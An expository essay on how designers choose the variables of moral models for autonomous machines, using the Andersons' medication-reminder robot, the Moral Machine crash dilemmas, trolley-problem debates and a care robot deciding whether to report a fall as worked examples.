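# Choosing the variables of a moral model for an autonomous system

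## What a moral model is and what makes a variable relevant

A moral model is a procedure that takes a fixed list of facts about each action a machine could take and returns which actions are right, permitted or preferable. Engineers and philosophers build such models for machines that act without a person approving every step, such as care robots and self-driving cars. A variable is a fact that the model records, together with the range of values it can take; many writers call it a feature, factor or attribute. Somebody has to choose the variables before any calculation starts. If the list lacks a fact that matters, the machine can do the wrong thing even when it calculates correctly.

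Machine ethics, the field that studies these questions, concerns the conduct of machines themselves, whereas computer ethics mostly concerns what people do with machines. James Gips compared ways of building an ethical robot in 1991, and Roger Clarke published a critique of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics in 1993. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) credits J. Storrs Hall with coining the field's name in 2000, while Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* points to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. In 2004, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed programming ethical principles into robots. A year later they helped organize the first international symposium on machine ethics.

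### The robot and the refused dose

In 2010 the Andersons put an ethical principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to act on one. Nao finds a patient, brings a medicine, reminds the patient to take it and can e-mail an overseer, usually a physician. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again or notify the overseer.

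The physician gives the robot five facts in advance: when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to arrive, the most good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates three duties, and it recalculates as the hours pass. The duties are to prevent harm, to secure the benefit of the medicine, and to respect the patient's autonomy, which the robot violates by nagging or by reporting the patient too soon. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. The three duty levels are the model's variables. The full set of values for a given refusal is that refusal's description, and the model's answer is the verdict.

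The numbers are easiest to follow in an earlier program. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built an adviser, MedEthEx, for a health worker whose competent adult patient has turned down a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. (In the elder-care version, notifying the overseer takes the place of trying again.) Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases, with scores here in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

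| Treatment and reason for refusal | Accept | Try again | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic; long-standing religious belief | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| Drug that eases the symptoms of a passing virus; false rumour that it is unsafe | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that adds a few months of life; patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
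| Safe removal of a large benign growth on the face; depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

A model of this kind has two steps. The first, d, reduces the whole situation s, including details nobody thought to mention, to a description, d(s) = (x1, ..., xn). The second is a rule, f, which turns the description into a verdict, f(x1, ..., xn). In MedEthEx, n is six because the description consists of three scores for each of two options.

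The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Each variable gets a weight, a number for how much it counts; the program multiplies scores by weights, adds them up and picks the option with the higher total. Anderson and colleagues rejected this as not expressive enough, and their own table bears them out. Let h, b and a be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. In the antibiotic case accepting wins by 3 points on autonomy and loses by 4 on each of the others, so the sum comes out right only if 3a > 4(h + b). In the chemotherapy case trying again has to win, which requires h + b > a. Together these give 3a > 4a, and no positive weight satisfies that. (The trouble is partly in the scale. Score a fully autonomous refusal +5 instead of +2 and there are weights that fit all four cases.)

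The project used a learning method that looks for logical conditions covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The rule it found was to challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the right answer on the 14 that the program had not trained on. The right answers were those in line with a 1989 discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and with the judgment of the project's own ethicist. This result is decent evidence for f but no evidence for d, because somebody had already reduced every case to the same three duties before the test began.

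### When a list is sufficient

A list of variables is sufficient when situations with the same description always have the same correct verdict. If d(s) is the description of situation s and V(s) is the correct verdict, then d(s) = d(t) must imply V(s) = V(t). When this condition holds, some rule gets every case right, though it may be only an enormous lookup table. When it fails for even one pair, no rule can, because the rule must return the same answer for both situations, and better weights or more training data won't change that.

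Suppose two patients on the same ward, both competent adults, refuse the same antibiotic, and going without it would do each of them some harm and lose them some benefit. Mr. A has turned down medicines all his life on religious grounds and understands what he is giving up. Mrs. B is hard of hearing and thought the robot was offering her a second dose. If the model takes every refusal by a competent adult at face value, both patients get the same description: −1, −1, +2 for accepting the refusal and +1, +1, −1 for trying again. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives exactly these scores for a patient like Mr. A and reports that the answer from medical ethics is to accept the refusal. That answer is plainly wrong for Mrs. B, because someone should ask her again, loudly enough for her to hear.

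MedEthEx can separate the two. Its autonomy scale gives accepting a refusal +2 when the health worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 when the worker does not. With +1, Mrs. B's scores for accepting become −1, −1, +1, the same as the chemotherapy row of the table. This one-point difference changes the verdict to trying again.

But a person has to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues count it as such only if the patient understands the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment, and is free of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. MedEthEx asks its user about these matters, but Nao has nobody to ask. The Andersons assume that Nao's patient is adult and competent, and none of the physician's five facts concerns why a patient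 might refuse. The principle they report for Nao also lacks the condition about autonomy. It requires the robot to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Under that rule Nao would report both patients, although it should not report Mr. A. If it accepted every refusal, it would fail to report Mrs. B, whom it should report. An unnecessary e-mail to a doctor is a fairly minor mistake, but only because Nao's possible actions are so limited.

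Anderson and Anderson state the test in almost this form. They write that when two dilemmas seem to have the same profile but ethicists recommend different actions, either one dilemma has a relevant feature that nobody has yet identified or the scale is too coarse. The case of Mrs. B is an example of a missing feature. A scale is too coarse if, say, "some harm" covers both a day's headache and a week in hospital. Their later program, GenEth, uses such disagreements to find new variables.

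In this test, a single clash proves that a list is insufficient, but a long run without clashes is only weak evidence that the list is sufficient, because a situation has endless facts and nobody can check every pair. The test also takes the correct verdicts as given. Where ethicists disagree about the verdict, the Andersons advise that machines should probably not act at all.

### Relevant, salient and predictive

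A variable is morally relevant if changing it can change the correct verdict in at least some situations, even if it makes no difference in others. Mr. A, the religious patient in the table, will probably die without the antibiotic, but the correct answer is still to accept his refusal, because in this model no amount of harm changes the verdict when a refusal is fully autonomous. When a refusal rests on a misunderstanding, as Mrs. B's does, harm can decide the verdict. Harm and autonomy therefore interact, meaning that the moral effect of one depends on the value of the other. A designer who tested harm only on patients like Mr. A would remove it from the list of variables and get Mrs. B's case wrong.

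Relevance is easy to confuse with salience, which is a fact's power to draw attention. The verdict on the fourth patient depends on how much the surgery would improve his life and on the fact that depression seems to lie behind his refusal. Anyone would notice the growth on his face first, but its appearance doesn't in itself affect the verdict, since an invisible condition with the same effects would get the same answer. In the chemotherapy case, the decisive fact is a false belief that a short summary of the case could easily omit.

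Other variables predict what people will say about a case, but that alone doesn't make them morally relevant. Laakasuo and colleagues ran a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150, in which participants read about a nurse whom a doctor orders to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The participants accepted this more readily from a human nurse than from a robot, so anyone who wants to forecast public reactions needs to record whether the nurse was human or a robot. Including that fact in a moral model requires an argument that the patient suffers a different wrong when a robot gives the medication. There may be such an argument, but the survey answers don't provide it. A variable can also be both predictive and relevant, such as whether the nurse respects the patient's autonomy. The same participants thought better of both human and robot nurses who did.

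Moral theory also affects which variables belong on the list. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means choosing an option whose expected welfare is good enough. On that view, Mrs. B's mishearing matters only to the extent that it affects her own or others' expected welfare. The Andersons, by contrast, count respect for a patient's decision as a duty in its own right.

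### Why a model leaves things out

Scientists don't try to include every variable in their models. Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, explains why and argues that much of moral philosophy already works the same way. His example is a fish pond. Let N be the number of fish as a fraction of what the pond can hold, and let next month's value be 4N(1 − N). The equation omits fishing and treats all fish as alike. The modeller studies this idealised representation in place of the pond because the pond is too complex, or too poorly understood, to represent in full. Leaving things out also lets the modeller isolate one factor from the rest.

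Roussos separates idealisations that leave out a property, as when an astronomer treats a planet as a point, from those that put in a false one, such as a slope without friction, though he admits that the line is blurry. Either kind can produce artefacts, which are results that come from the simplification and not from the world. In his own pond model, for example, a pond that starts half full is full within a month (4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1) and then has no fish (4 × 1 × 0 = 0). He recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying an assumption to see whether the result still holds. Changing "understood the question" from yes to no for a patient who refuses an antibiotic is a small sensitivity analysis, and it changes the verdict.

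What a model may safely omit depends on its purpose. Roussos borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, who compares two models of water. A physicist treats water as a continuous medium to predict waves, and as a collection of particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads. The models contradict each other, but each works in its own domain. Roussos concludes that a counterexample from outside the intended domain does not refute a model, provided the modeller can give a principled reason for the boundary. The Andersons' "adult and competent" is such a boundary. It works well enough for a philosopher, who can set the model aside when a patient is confused. But a robot on a ward applies its model to every patient it attends, so the people who deploy it have to check that each patient is a competent adult, or build that check into the robot.

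Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, go further and urge ethicists to use models more widely. Hardman and Hutchinson (2023), in *Whose models?*, think this is a mistake, at least in medicine. Ecologists can agree beforehand on which facts help explain fish numbers. Hardman and Hutchinson object that ethical debates are about which facts are morally relevant, so a modeller who leaves facts out settles part of the question before the debate begins. They want people to look closely at actual situations instead.

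Hardman and Hutchinson are right that choosing the variables is a moral judgment. Even testing whether a list is sufficient takes moral judgment, because the test needs correct verdicts from outside the model. A nurse can follow their alternative, close attention to situations, but Nao cannot, because it acts on some list of variables whether or not anyone has argued over it. Such attention is also how somebody would come across Mrs. B's case. Hardman and Hutchinson's argument does rule out treating the list as a technical preliminary, because leaving out the reason for a refusal already takes a position on which refusals deserve respect.

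## Fixing the decision, the options and the time span, with self-driving cars as the example

Designers have to decide what the choice is before they can list the variables. Nao's designers did not give it the option of asking a patient why she had refused, so they had no reason to include her answer as a variable, and the model left out the most important fact about Mrs. B. Much of the research on self-driving cars has the same problem on a far larger scale, because it starts from a crash that can end in only two ways.

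### Nine variables and two outcomes

In June 2016 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that it collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each screen showed a driverless car that could not save everyone, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

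The scenes varied in nine respects:

- whether the victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their gender
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to save them

Users judged 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and each of the first six variables was the focus of two others. The last three variables varied at random throughout. Groups had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters, which made about 26 million possible dilemmas.

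Awad and colleagues measured a variable's influence as the probability that users spared characters with one value of the variable minus the probability that they spared characters with the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, the fit and people of high status, though less strongly, and had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. A group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia favoured the young much less than the others did. Averaging can also hide interactions between variables. If users held jaywalking against adults but not against children, a single figure for lawfulness would not show it.

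The design held many factors constant. Every character was certain to live or die, and the car always knew who was an adult, a child or a doctor. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. None of the characters was the user's friend or relative. The scenes included neither the cause of the brake failure nor the car's speed, and the crossing signal was the only piece of traffic law in them. Because these facts were missing from all 26 million dilemmas, more responses could not have shown whether any of them mattered.

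### A third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the two-outcome format had produced some of the preferences. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about how to program cars, taking one variable at a time and leaving out the pets. About half had to pick a side, for example by saying whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. Of these, 87.7% chose to save women. The rest could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every variable except the number of lives.

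Awad and colleagues answered in a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article. They pointed out that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, and that one could just as accurately have offered people a car that kills children and the elderly indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the complaint. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the third answer was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, and for ignoring social status 84.7%, but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it. According to the reply, support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions. (The second survey also drew on a different sample, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.)

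The reply also drew on sliders that Moral Machine users could set for each variable after their 13 decisions, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most users still favoured the young. The sliders started from positions calculated from each user's earlier decisions, which may have kept some answers close to those decisions. Both methods therefore suggest that few people want cars to choose by gender or status, even if they do so themselves when given only two outcomes. The methods gave different results for age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted children and the elderly treated alike.

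The third answer also changes what the decision is. In a single crash, a car can only stay on course or swerve, and if it ignores gender it still needs some other basis for choosing. Treating men and women equally becomes an option only when someone is choosing a rule for every car. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts a similar decision that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Someone must program a self-driving ambulance in advance, either always to put speed to the hospital first, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Unlike someone looking at a picture of one crash, a person choosing such a rule has reason to ask how often each kind of emergency arises and how pedestrians will behave once they know the rule.

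In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules that, as Awad and colleagues report them, put human life above animal life and prohibit any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. The rules leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but they bar people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't. A designer who follows these rules leaves age out of the model on purpose. But the ban covers the choice of victim, and a car makes other decisions too. A child beside the road may be more likely than an adult to run into it, so a car that detects a child has a good reason to slow down. A designer therefore has to know which decision the model is for before deciding whether to include age.

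### The argument over trolley cases

The Moral Machine's format comes from the trolley problem, a family of imagined cases that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workmen or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. A surgeon can let five patients die or kill a sixth person and transplant that person's organs into them. Most people think the driver may steer but the surgeon may not kill. Both cases are a choice between five deaths and one, so if most people are right, something besides the number of deaths is morally relevant.

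Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor guide to real crashes, and Noah Goodall published a similar argument that year. Nyholm later restated the objection with two main points. People in trolley cases know exactly what will follow from each action, whereas a car can only estimate probabilities. Teachers who present the cases also tell students to set aside questions of legal and moral responsibility, which are unavoidable after a real crash. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the cases could arise. He argues that a car going slowly enough to choose between victims will rarely have to, and that a car going too fast to stop won't have enough control to choose.

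Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that in practice the car should perform its best emergency stop. If so, the dilemma arises only because it leaves out the best option. According to Nyholm, the argument applies to a car in working order, so it does not cover the Moral Machine's example of failed brakes. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, is willing to assume that one should divert the trolley, but still concludes that a car should not swerve if that would impose risks on others. This conclusion rests on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road.

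*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling 2019) gives the fullest defence, comparing trolley cases with the ideal gas law. The law describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases, even though it assumes particles that have no size and lose no energy when they collide. Similarly, a trolley case can show that a property affects what is permissible even if no car ever faces that case. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill several pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If that is right, the car's duty must involve more than minimising harm, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter.

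The philosopher James Wilson has applied a distinction from experimental science to thought experiments, and it resolves much of this dispute. A thought experiment has internal validity if people's verdicts respond to the factor its author wants to test, and external validity if those verdicts carry over to situations outside it. Keeling's case is strongest on internal validity. The driver and the surgeon face the same numbers, so the numbers can't explain why people judge them differently. The two cases also differ in other ways, so philosophers went on to build dozens of variants. The Moral Machine has weaker internal validity, because Bigman and Gray found that much of the apparent gender preference was due to the lack of a third answer.

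The critics are mostly right about external validity. Antti Kauppinen argues that a person whose recklessness caused the danger may fairly bear more of the risk, and trolley cases generally leave such differences out. Kamm agrees, according to Nyholm. She defends using carefully built trolley cases to draw moral distinctions, but she does not think we can assume that people in a car crash are equally innocent, as the people at risk in those cases are. She also complains that many driverless-car dilemmas miss the trolley literature's question of when someone may kill a few innocent people to save more.

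Keeling replies that the distinction between killing and letting die is no less relevant when other properties are relevant too. He is right, because a relevant variable need not decide every case. But its effect may depend on who was at fault or how likely the harm was, so a trolley case can make a variable a candidate for the model without settling how much it should count on a road. Keeling doesn't claim much more than this. He accepts that cars could not follow crash instructions derived from trolley cases, because the instructions assume knowledge that a car won't have. He wants the cases to inform the people who design the car.

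LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to a different use of the cases, as a benchmark that scores a machine's ethics by how often its answers match people's. Three members of the Moral Machine team had proposed automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's answers. LaCroix calls such benchmarking a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer and the score measures only agreement with a survey. If he is right, dilemmas also cannot test whether a list of variables is sufficient, since that test needs correct verdicts. His claim looks too strong for cases such as the surgeon's, where hardly anyone thinks the killing is permissible. It fits the choice between three elderly pedestrians and three passengers much better.

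### Two identical branches

The notation can also remove a variable. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, consider describing moral choices to a machine with game trees, the diagrams that game theorists use for decisions involving several people. A tree has a branch for each possible action, and each branch ends in a list of numbers for how well each person fares. In their example a runaway train will kill person 2 unless person 1 switches it to another track, where it will kill person 3. Write 0 for someone who is unharmed and −1 for someone who dies, with the three people in order:

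- leave the train alone: (0, −1, 0)
- switch the train: (0, 0, −1)

Swapping the names of persons 2 and 3 turns each branch into the other. The words "leave alone" and "switch" are labels for the reader and not formally part of the tree, so any rule that uses only the tree and does not favour people by name must rate the two actions equally. Yet many philosophers and other people think that switching the train here is wrong and leaving it alone is not. Whoever chose this tree left out the difference between killing and letting die.

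Conitzer and colleagues propose a small fix, marking one action at each decision point as the passive one. The two branches then have different descriptions, so a rule can treat them differently. Someone who thinks that only deaths matter can still give the label no weight.

Somebody still has to decide which action gets the label, because it records a moral judgment about what the car is responsible for, which no sensor can supply. The decision is easy with the train, where the passive action is to do nothing, but a moving car is always doing something. In Keeling's example, braking counts as letting the pedestrians die, even though it takes a command to the brakes. On a bend, a car that doesn't steer leaves the road. A program that labeled whichever action needed the fewest commands would get both cases wrong.

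### Braking before a crossing

Most of a car's decisions are less dramatic. As it nears a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, it has to choose how hard to brake without knowing whether she will step out. Keeling sets out the standard model of such a choice. It has a set of possible worlds, here one in which she steps out and one in which she doesn't. The car assigns each world ω a probability, cr(ω), and each outcome x a moral value, u(x). It picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of cr(ω)u(x) over all the worlds, where x is the action's outcome in ω.

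Suppose the values are as follows, in invented units of harm, so the lowest total is best. Braking also puts people in the car behind at risk, whether or not the pedestrian moves.

| Action | Harm to pedestrian if she steps out | Harm to people behind, either way | Expected total if she steps out with probability 2% | Expected total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
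| Brake gently | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 1.5 | 1.54 | 1.7 |

If the pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out, the car should brake gently, and at 10% it should brake hard, so the probability is a morally relevant variable. The Moral Machine removed this uncertainty. When the outcome is certain, gentle braking is never best, because the car should keep its speed if the pedestrian will stay put and brake hard if she will step out. Gentle braking is best only when the probability is between about 0.6% and 5.6%, so a designer who studied only cases with certain outcomes might leave out the option that a careful driver uses most.

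Leaving out some of the people affected causes similar problems. If the model omits the people in the car behind, the third column disappears and hard braking has the lowest expected harm at every probability above zero. The car would brake hard for every person standing near a kerb, and the model would include no harm from doing so.

Keeling argues that trolley cases are just as useful when outcomes are uncertain, because they help to settle the values u(x), which a designer needs in any case. That seems right for the distinction between killing and letting die. But some variables, such as how risk is distributed, exist only where there is risk, so cases in which everyone's fate is certain can't help to settle them. For example, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 whether one person faces a 10% chance of death or ten people each face a 1% chance, but many people would think the first arrangement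 less fair.

In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published a trajectory planner, a program that selects a car's path, built around variables of this kind. For each path, it estimates how likely a collision is with each road user and how much harm the collision would do, and multiplies the two to get a risk. It then takes account of the total risk, the risk to whoever is worst off, how equally the path treats people, who is responsible for the danger, and whether any risk exceeds a set maximum. None of these is a personal characteristic of the sort the German commission excluded. They closely match the Moral Machine's nine variables only on the number of people at risk, the danger to passengers as against pedestrians and, to some extent, lawfulness.

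### When the decision starts and ends

The Moral Machine's dilemmas begin when a crash is already unavoidable. In a 2001 lecture that Nyholm describes, the novelist Dorothy Allison objected to this sort of starting point. Asked whether to send the only lifeboat to five people or to one, she refused to answer and said that the proper question was why there were not more lifeboats. Her response doesn't help the person steering the lifeboat, but the number of lifeboats is the decision that matters for whoever equips the ship. That decision depends on facts, such as the price of a lifeboat and the number of passengers, that nobody would list as relevant to the choice at sea.

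The starting point of a model affects which options and facts it includes, as a fatal crash shows. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix notes that the car's software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, person and other object, and that it made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A model of the last second, with the options of hitting her or swerving, would assume that she was a person. A model of the preceding seconds could include the choice of how fast to drive toward something the software can't identify, and would have to include the changing classification. Uber's decision was whether to test such software on a public street at all.

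Earlier events can also affect what people owe one another. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with the trust game, an experiment in which one player has $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to a second player, who may return some of it to the first. If the first player hands back $50, the second receives $150, and many people feel it would be wrong to keep all of it. A model that starts with the second player holding $150 leaves out the reason, which is that the first player took a risk on him.

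If the model's time span ends at the moment of impact, it can count deaths but not the years of disability that follow an injury. Similarly, a British score for allocating donated livers disregards any survival beyond five years. Designers can't follow consequences forever, so a sensible place to stop is where further consequences would be unlikely to change the verdict. Finding that point means looking some way past the proposed limit before adopting it.

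### Settling the decision first

A designer should be able to answer five questions before listing any variables. The table gives possible answers for the car at the crossing and some of the variables those answers add to the model.

| Question | Possible answer | Variables it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The car, within limits that its maker sets beforehand | What the sensors can detect in time; which facts the law forbids the car to use |
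| Between which options? | Keep speed, brake gently, brake hard, or slow down earlier | Stopping distance; road surface; whether an action does harm or allows it |
| Affecting whom? | The pedestrian, the passengers and people in nearby vehicles | Each person's exposure to injury; who created the danger |
| Over what period? | From the first sighting of the pedestrian until any injuries have run their course | Earlier speed; changes in classification; lasting disability |
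| With what uncertainty? | The car does not know whether she will step out, or always what it is seeing | Probability of each outcome; confidence in each classification |

The car's maker would answer the first question differently when choosing where to test the car, and most of the other answers would change too. The answers may also change as the designer adds variables. For example, if one variable is whether a parked van blocks the view of the crossing, the car's options should also include slowing down until the view clears.

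## Drawing up the list of candidate variables

Once the decision is fixed, the designer needs candidate variables, meaning those that may be morally relevant. They can come from moral philosophy, psychology, professional rules and law, and the people the decision affects. An invented case helps compare these sources.

Mrs. C is 81 and lives alone with a care robot that an agency supplies and her daughter pays for. One evening she falls in the bathroom. She gets up after a few minutes, says she is fine and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The robot can keep quiet, keep quiet for now but check on her every hour, urge her to tell someone herself, message the agency's nurse, message her daughter, or call an ambulance.

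### Two philosophers' lists

The term "prima facie duty", which the Andersons apply to Nao, comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, lists seven such duties, "without claiming completeness or finality":

- **fidelity:** keeping promises, including implied ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that comes with joining a conversation
- **reparation:** making up for one's own earlier wrongs
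- **gratitude:** returning services that others have done
- **justice:** preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve
- **beneficence:** improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure
- **self-improvement:** improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- **non-maleficence:** not injuring others, which Ross thinks is stricter than beneficence

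Each duty rests on a particular circumstance, so each suggests a fact to record. Fidelity depends on what the agency has promised, and it may have promised privacy to Mrs. C and a report of every fall to her daughter. Reparation matters if Mrs. C tripped over the robot's charging cable. Beneficence and non-maleficence require recording the good that help would do her and the harm that reporting the fall might do. Gratitude and self-improvement do not obviously apply to a machine.

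Several of these facts are about past events, such as the risk the first player took in the trust game. Ross argues that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, we should keep the promise, so the amount of good can't be all that matters.

But none of the seven duties is about what Mrs. C wants. Her request could go under beneficence, but there it would count only as a source of pleasure or distress. Ross was writing in 1930, before modern bioethics began to stress patient autonomy and informed consent. *Autonomy* (DeGrazia and Millum, 2021) credits that emphasis with transforming medical practice.

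In *Morality versus Slogans*, the American philosopher Bernard Gert (1989) starts from five harms that everyone avoids unless they have a reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five of his moral rules forbid causing these harms. Five more forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting the duties that come with one's job, family or circumstances.

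All ten rules have exceptions. To decide whether breaking one is justified, a person should first describe the situation by answering a fixed set of questions, which Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, regards as reminders of what people already know but may overlook. His book *Common Morality* (2004) has ten, which in paraphrase are:

1. Which moral rule would the act break?
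2. What harms would breaking it cause, avoid or prevent?
3. What does the person on the receiving end want and believe?
4. Does the agent stand in a relationship to that person, as a parent does to a child, that brings a duty to break such rules without consent?
5. What benefits would breaking the rule bring?
6. Would it stop that person from breaking a moral rule without good reason?
7. Is it a response to that person's having already broken one without good reason?
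8. Is there a better alternative?
9. Would the agent break the rule intentionally, or only knowingly, as a side effect?
10. Is this an emergency of a kind that nobody plans to be in?

Question 3 adds Mrs. C's request and her reasons for it. She may believe, perhaps wrongly, that one reported fall means a move to a care home. The five harms are also useful because they distinguish the pain and disability of a broken hip from the loss of freedom in a care home. Gert holds that people agree on what counts as a harm but sometimes rank harms differently, so a designer who merges them into one harm score has already taken a side in that disagreement.

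Gert's second step is to estimate what would happen if everyone knew that people are allowed to break the rule in such cases. If residents knew that robots report every fall, some would hide their falls or unplug the robot. This consequence is easy to miss when considering only Mrs. C's case.

The questions apply only when a rule is at stake. For Gert, helping others is good, but it is required only of people in special roles or circumstances. A neighbour who saw the fall through a window could keep quiet without having to justify it. The robot probably could not, because looking after Mrs. C is its job. That role is the same in every situation the robot meets, so its model doesn't need a variable for it. A designer who copied the model into a delivery robot would have to add one.

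### Psychology, professional rules and the people affected

Moral foundations theory is a psychological account of what people treat as moral concerns. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five foundations in 2004. Conitzer and colleagues recommend these and Gert's list as a source of features that apply to many kinds of decision. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) lists the current six foundations as care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression.

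In Mrs. C's case, care points to her injuries and liberty to her control over her own home. Loyalty raises the question of whom the robot would betray, since one woman lives with it and another pays for it. Degradation suggests adding humiliation, which Ross and Gert don't list separately. If the robot's camera recorded Mrs. C undressed on the bathroom floor, a report with pictures would humiliate her far more than a line of text.

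The theory describes what people care about, not what is morally relevant, and it is too coarse to use directly. Kierans and colleagues point out that equal shares, shares in proportion to contribution, and fair procedure all come under fairness, yet they can require different decisions. Somebody therefore has to decide what to record under fairness before it can be used as a variable.

Professional rules are more specific. The code of Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council requires nurses to keep patients' information confidential, share it with other professionals only when safety outweighs confidentiality, preserve patients' dignity, and be open about mistakes. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, adds a variable that neither philosopher lists separately: whether Mrs. C can make this decision now. The law presumes that she can, and an unwise choice does not prove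 otherwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain, even a temporary one caused by a blow to the head, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision.

These rules were written for people. A nurse visits for half an hour and learns of a fall if someone mentions it, whereas the robot may see every fall, quarrel and glass of wine. A rule about when to share information therefore does not settle how much the robot should collect. A rule may also serve the interests of whoever wrote it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, not every code that a group puts forward is a moral code. If the agency requires its robots to report all falls in order to avoid lawsuits, we need a further argument to show that this requirement matters morally.

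The people affected know things that no general list includes. Suppose the designers interview them. Mrs. C mentions that her family began visiting care homes after her last fall, and that she couldn't bear anyone to see the pictures. Her daughter explains that the agency promised to report every fall. The nurse wants to know whether Mrs. C hit her head and whether she takes blood thinners, because together these raise the risk of bleeding in the brain, sometimes hours later. Interviews also miss things, because people leave out what is embarrassing or inconvenient, and residents with advanced dementia may be unable to take part.

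### Comparing the lists

| Candidate variable | Ross | Gert | Moral foundations | Codes and law | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How badly she may be hurt | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What she may lose if others find out | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What the agency promised, and to whom | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| What she wants, and why | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether a report would humiliate her | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
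| Whether the robot helped to cause the fall | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Whether she can make this decision now | – | – | – | yes | – |
| How residents will behave once they know the policy | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Whether she hit her head or takes blood thinners | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Whether the robot owes anyone gratitude | yes | – | – | – | – |

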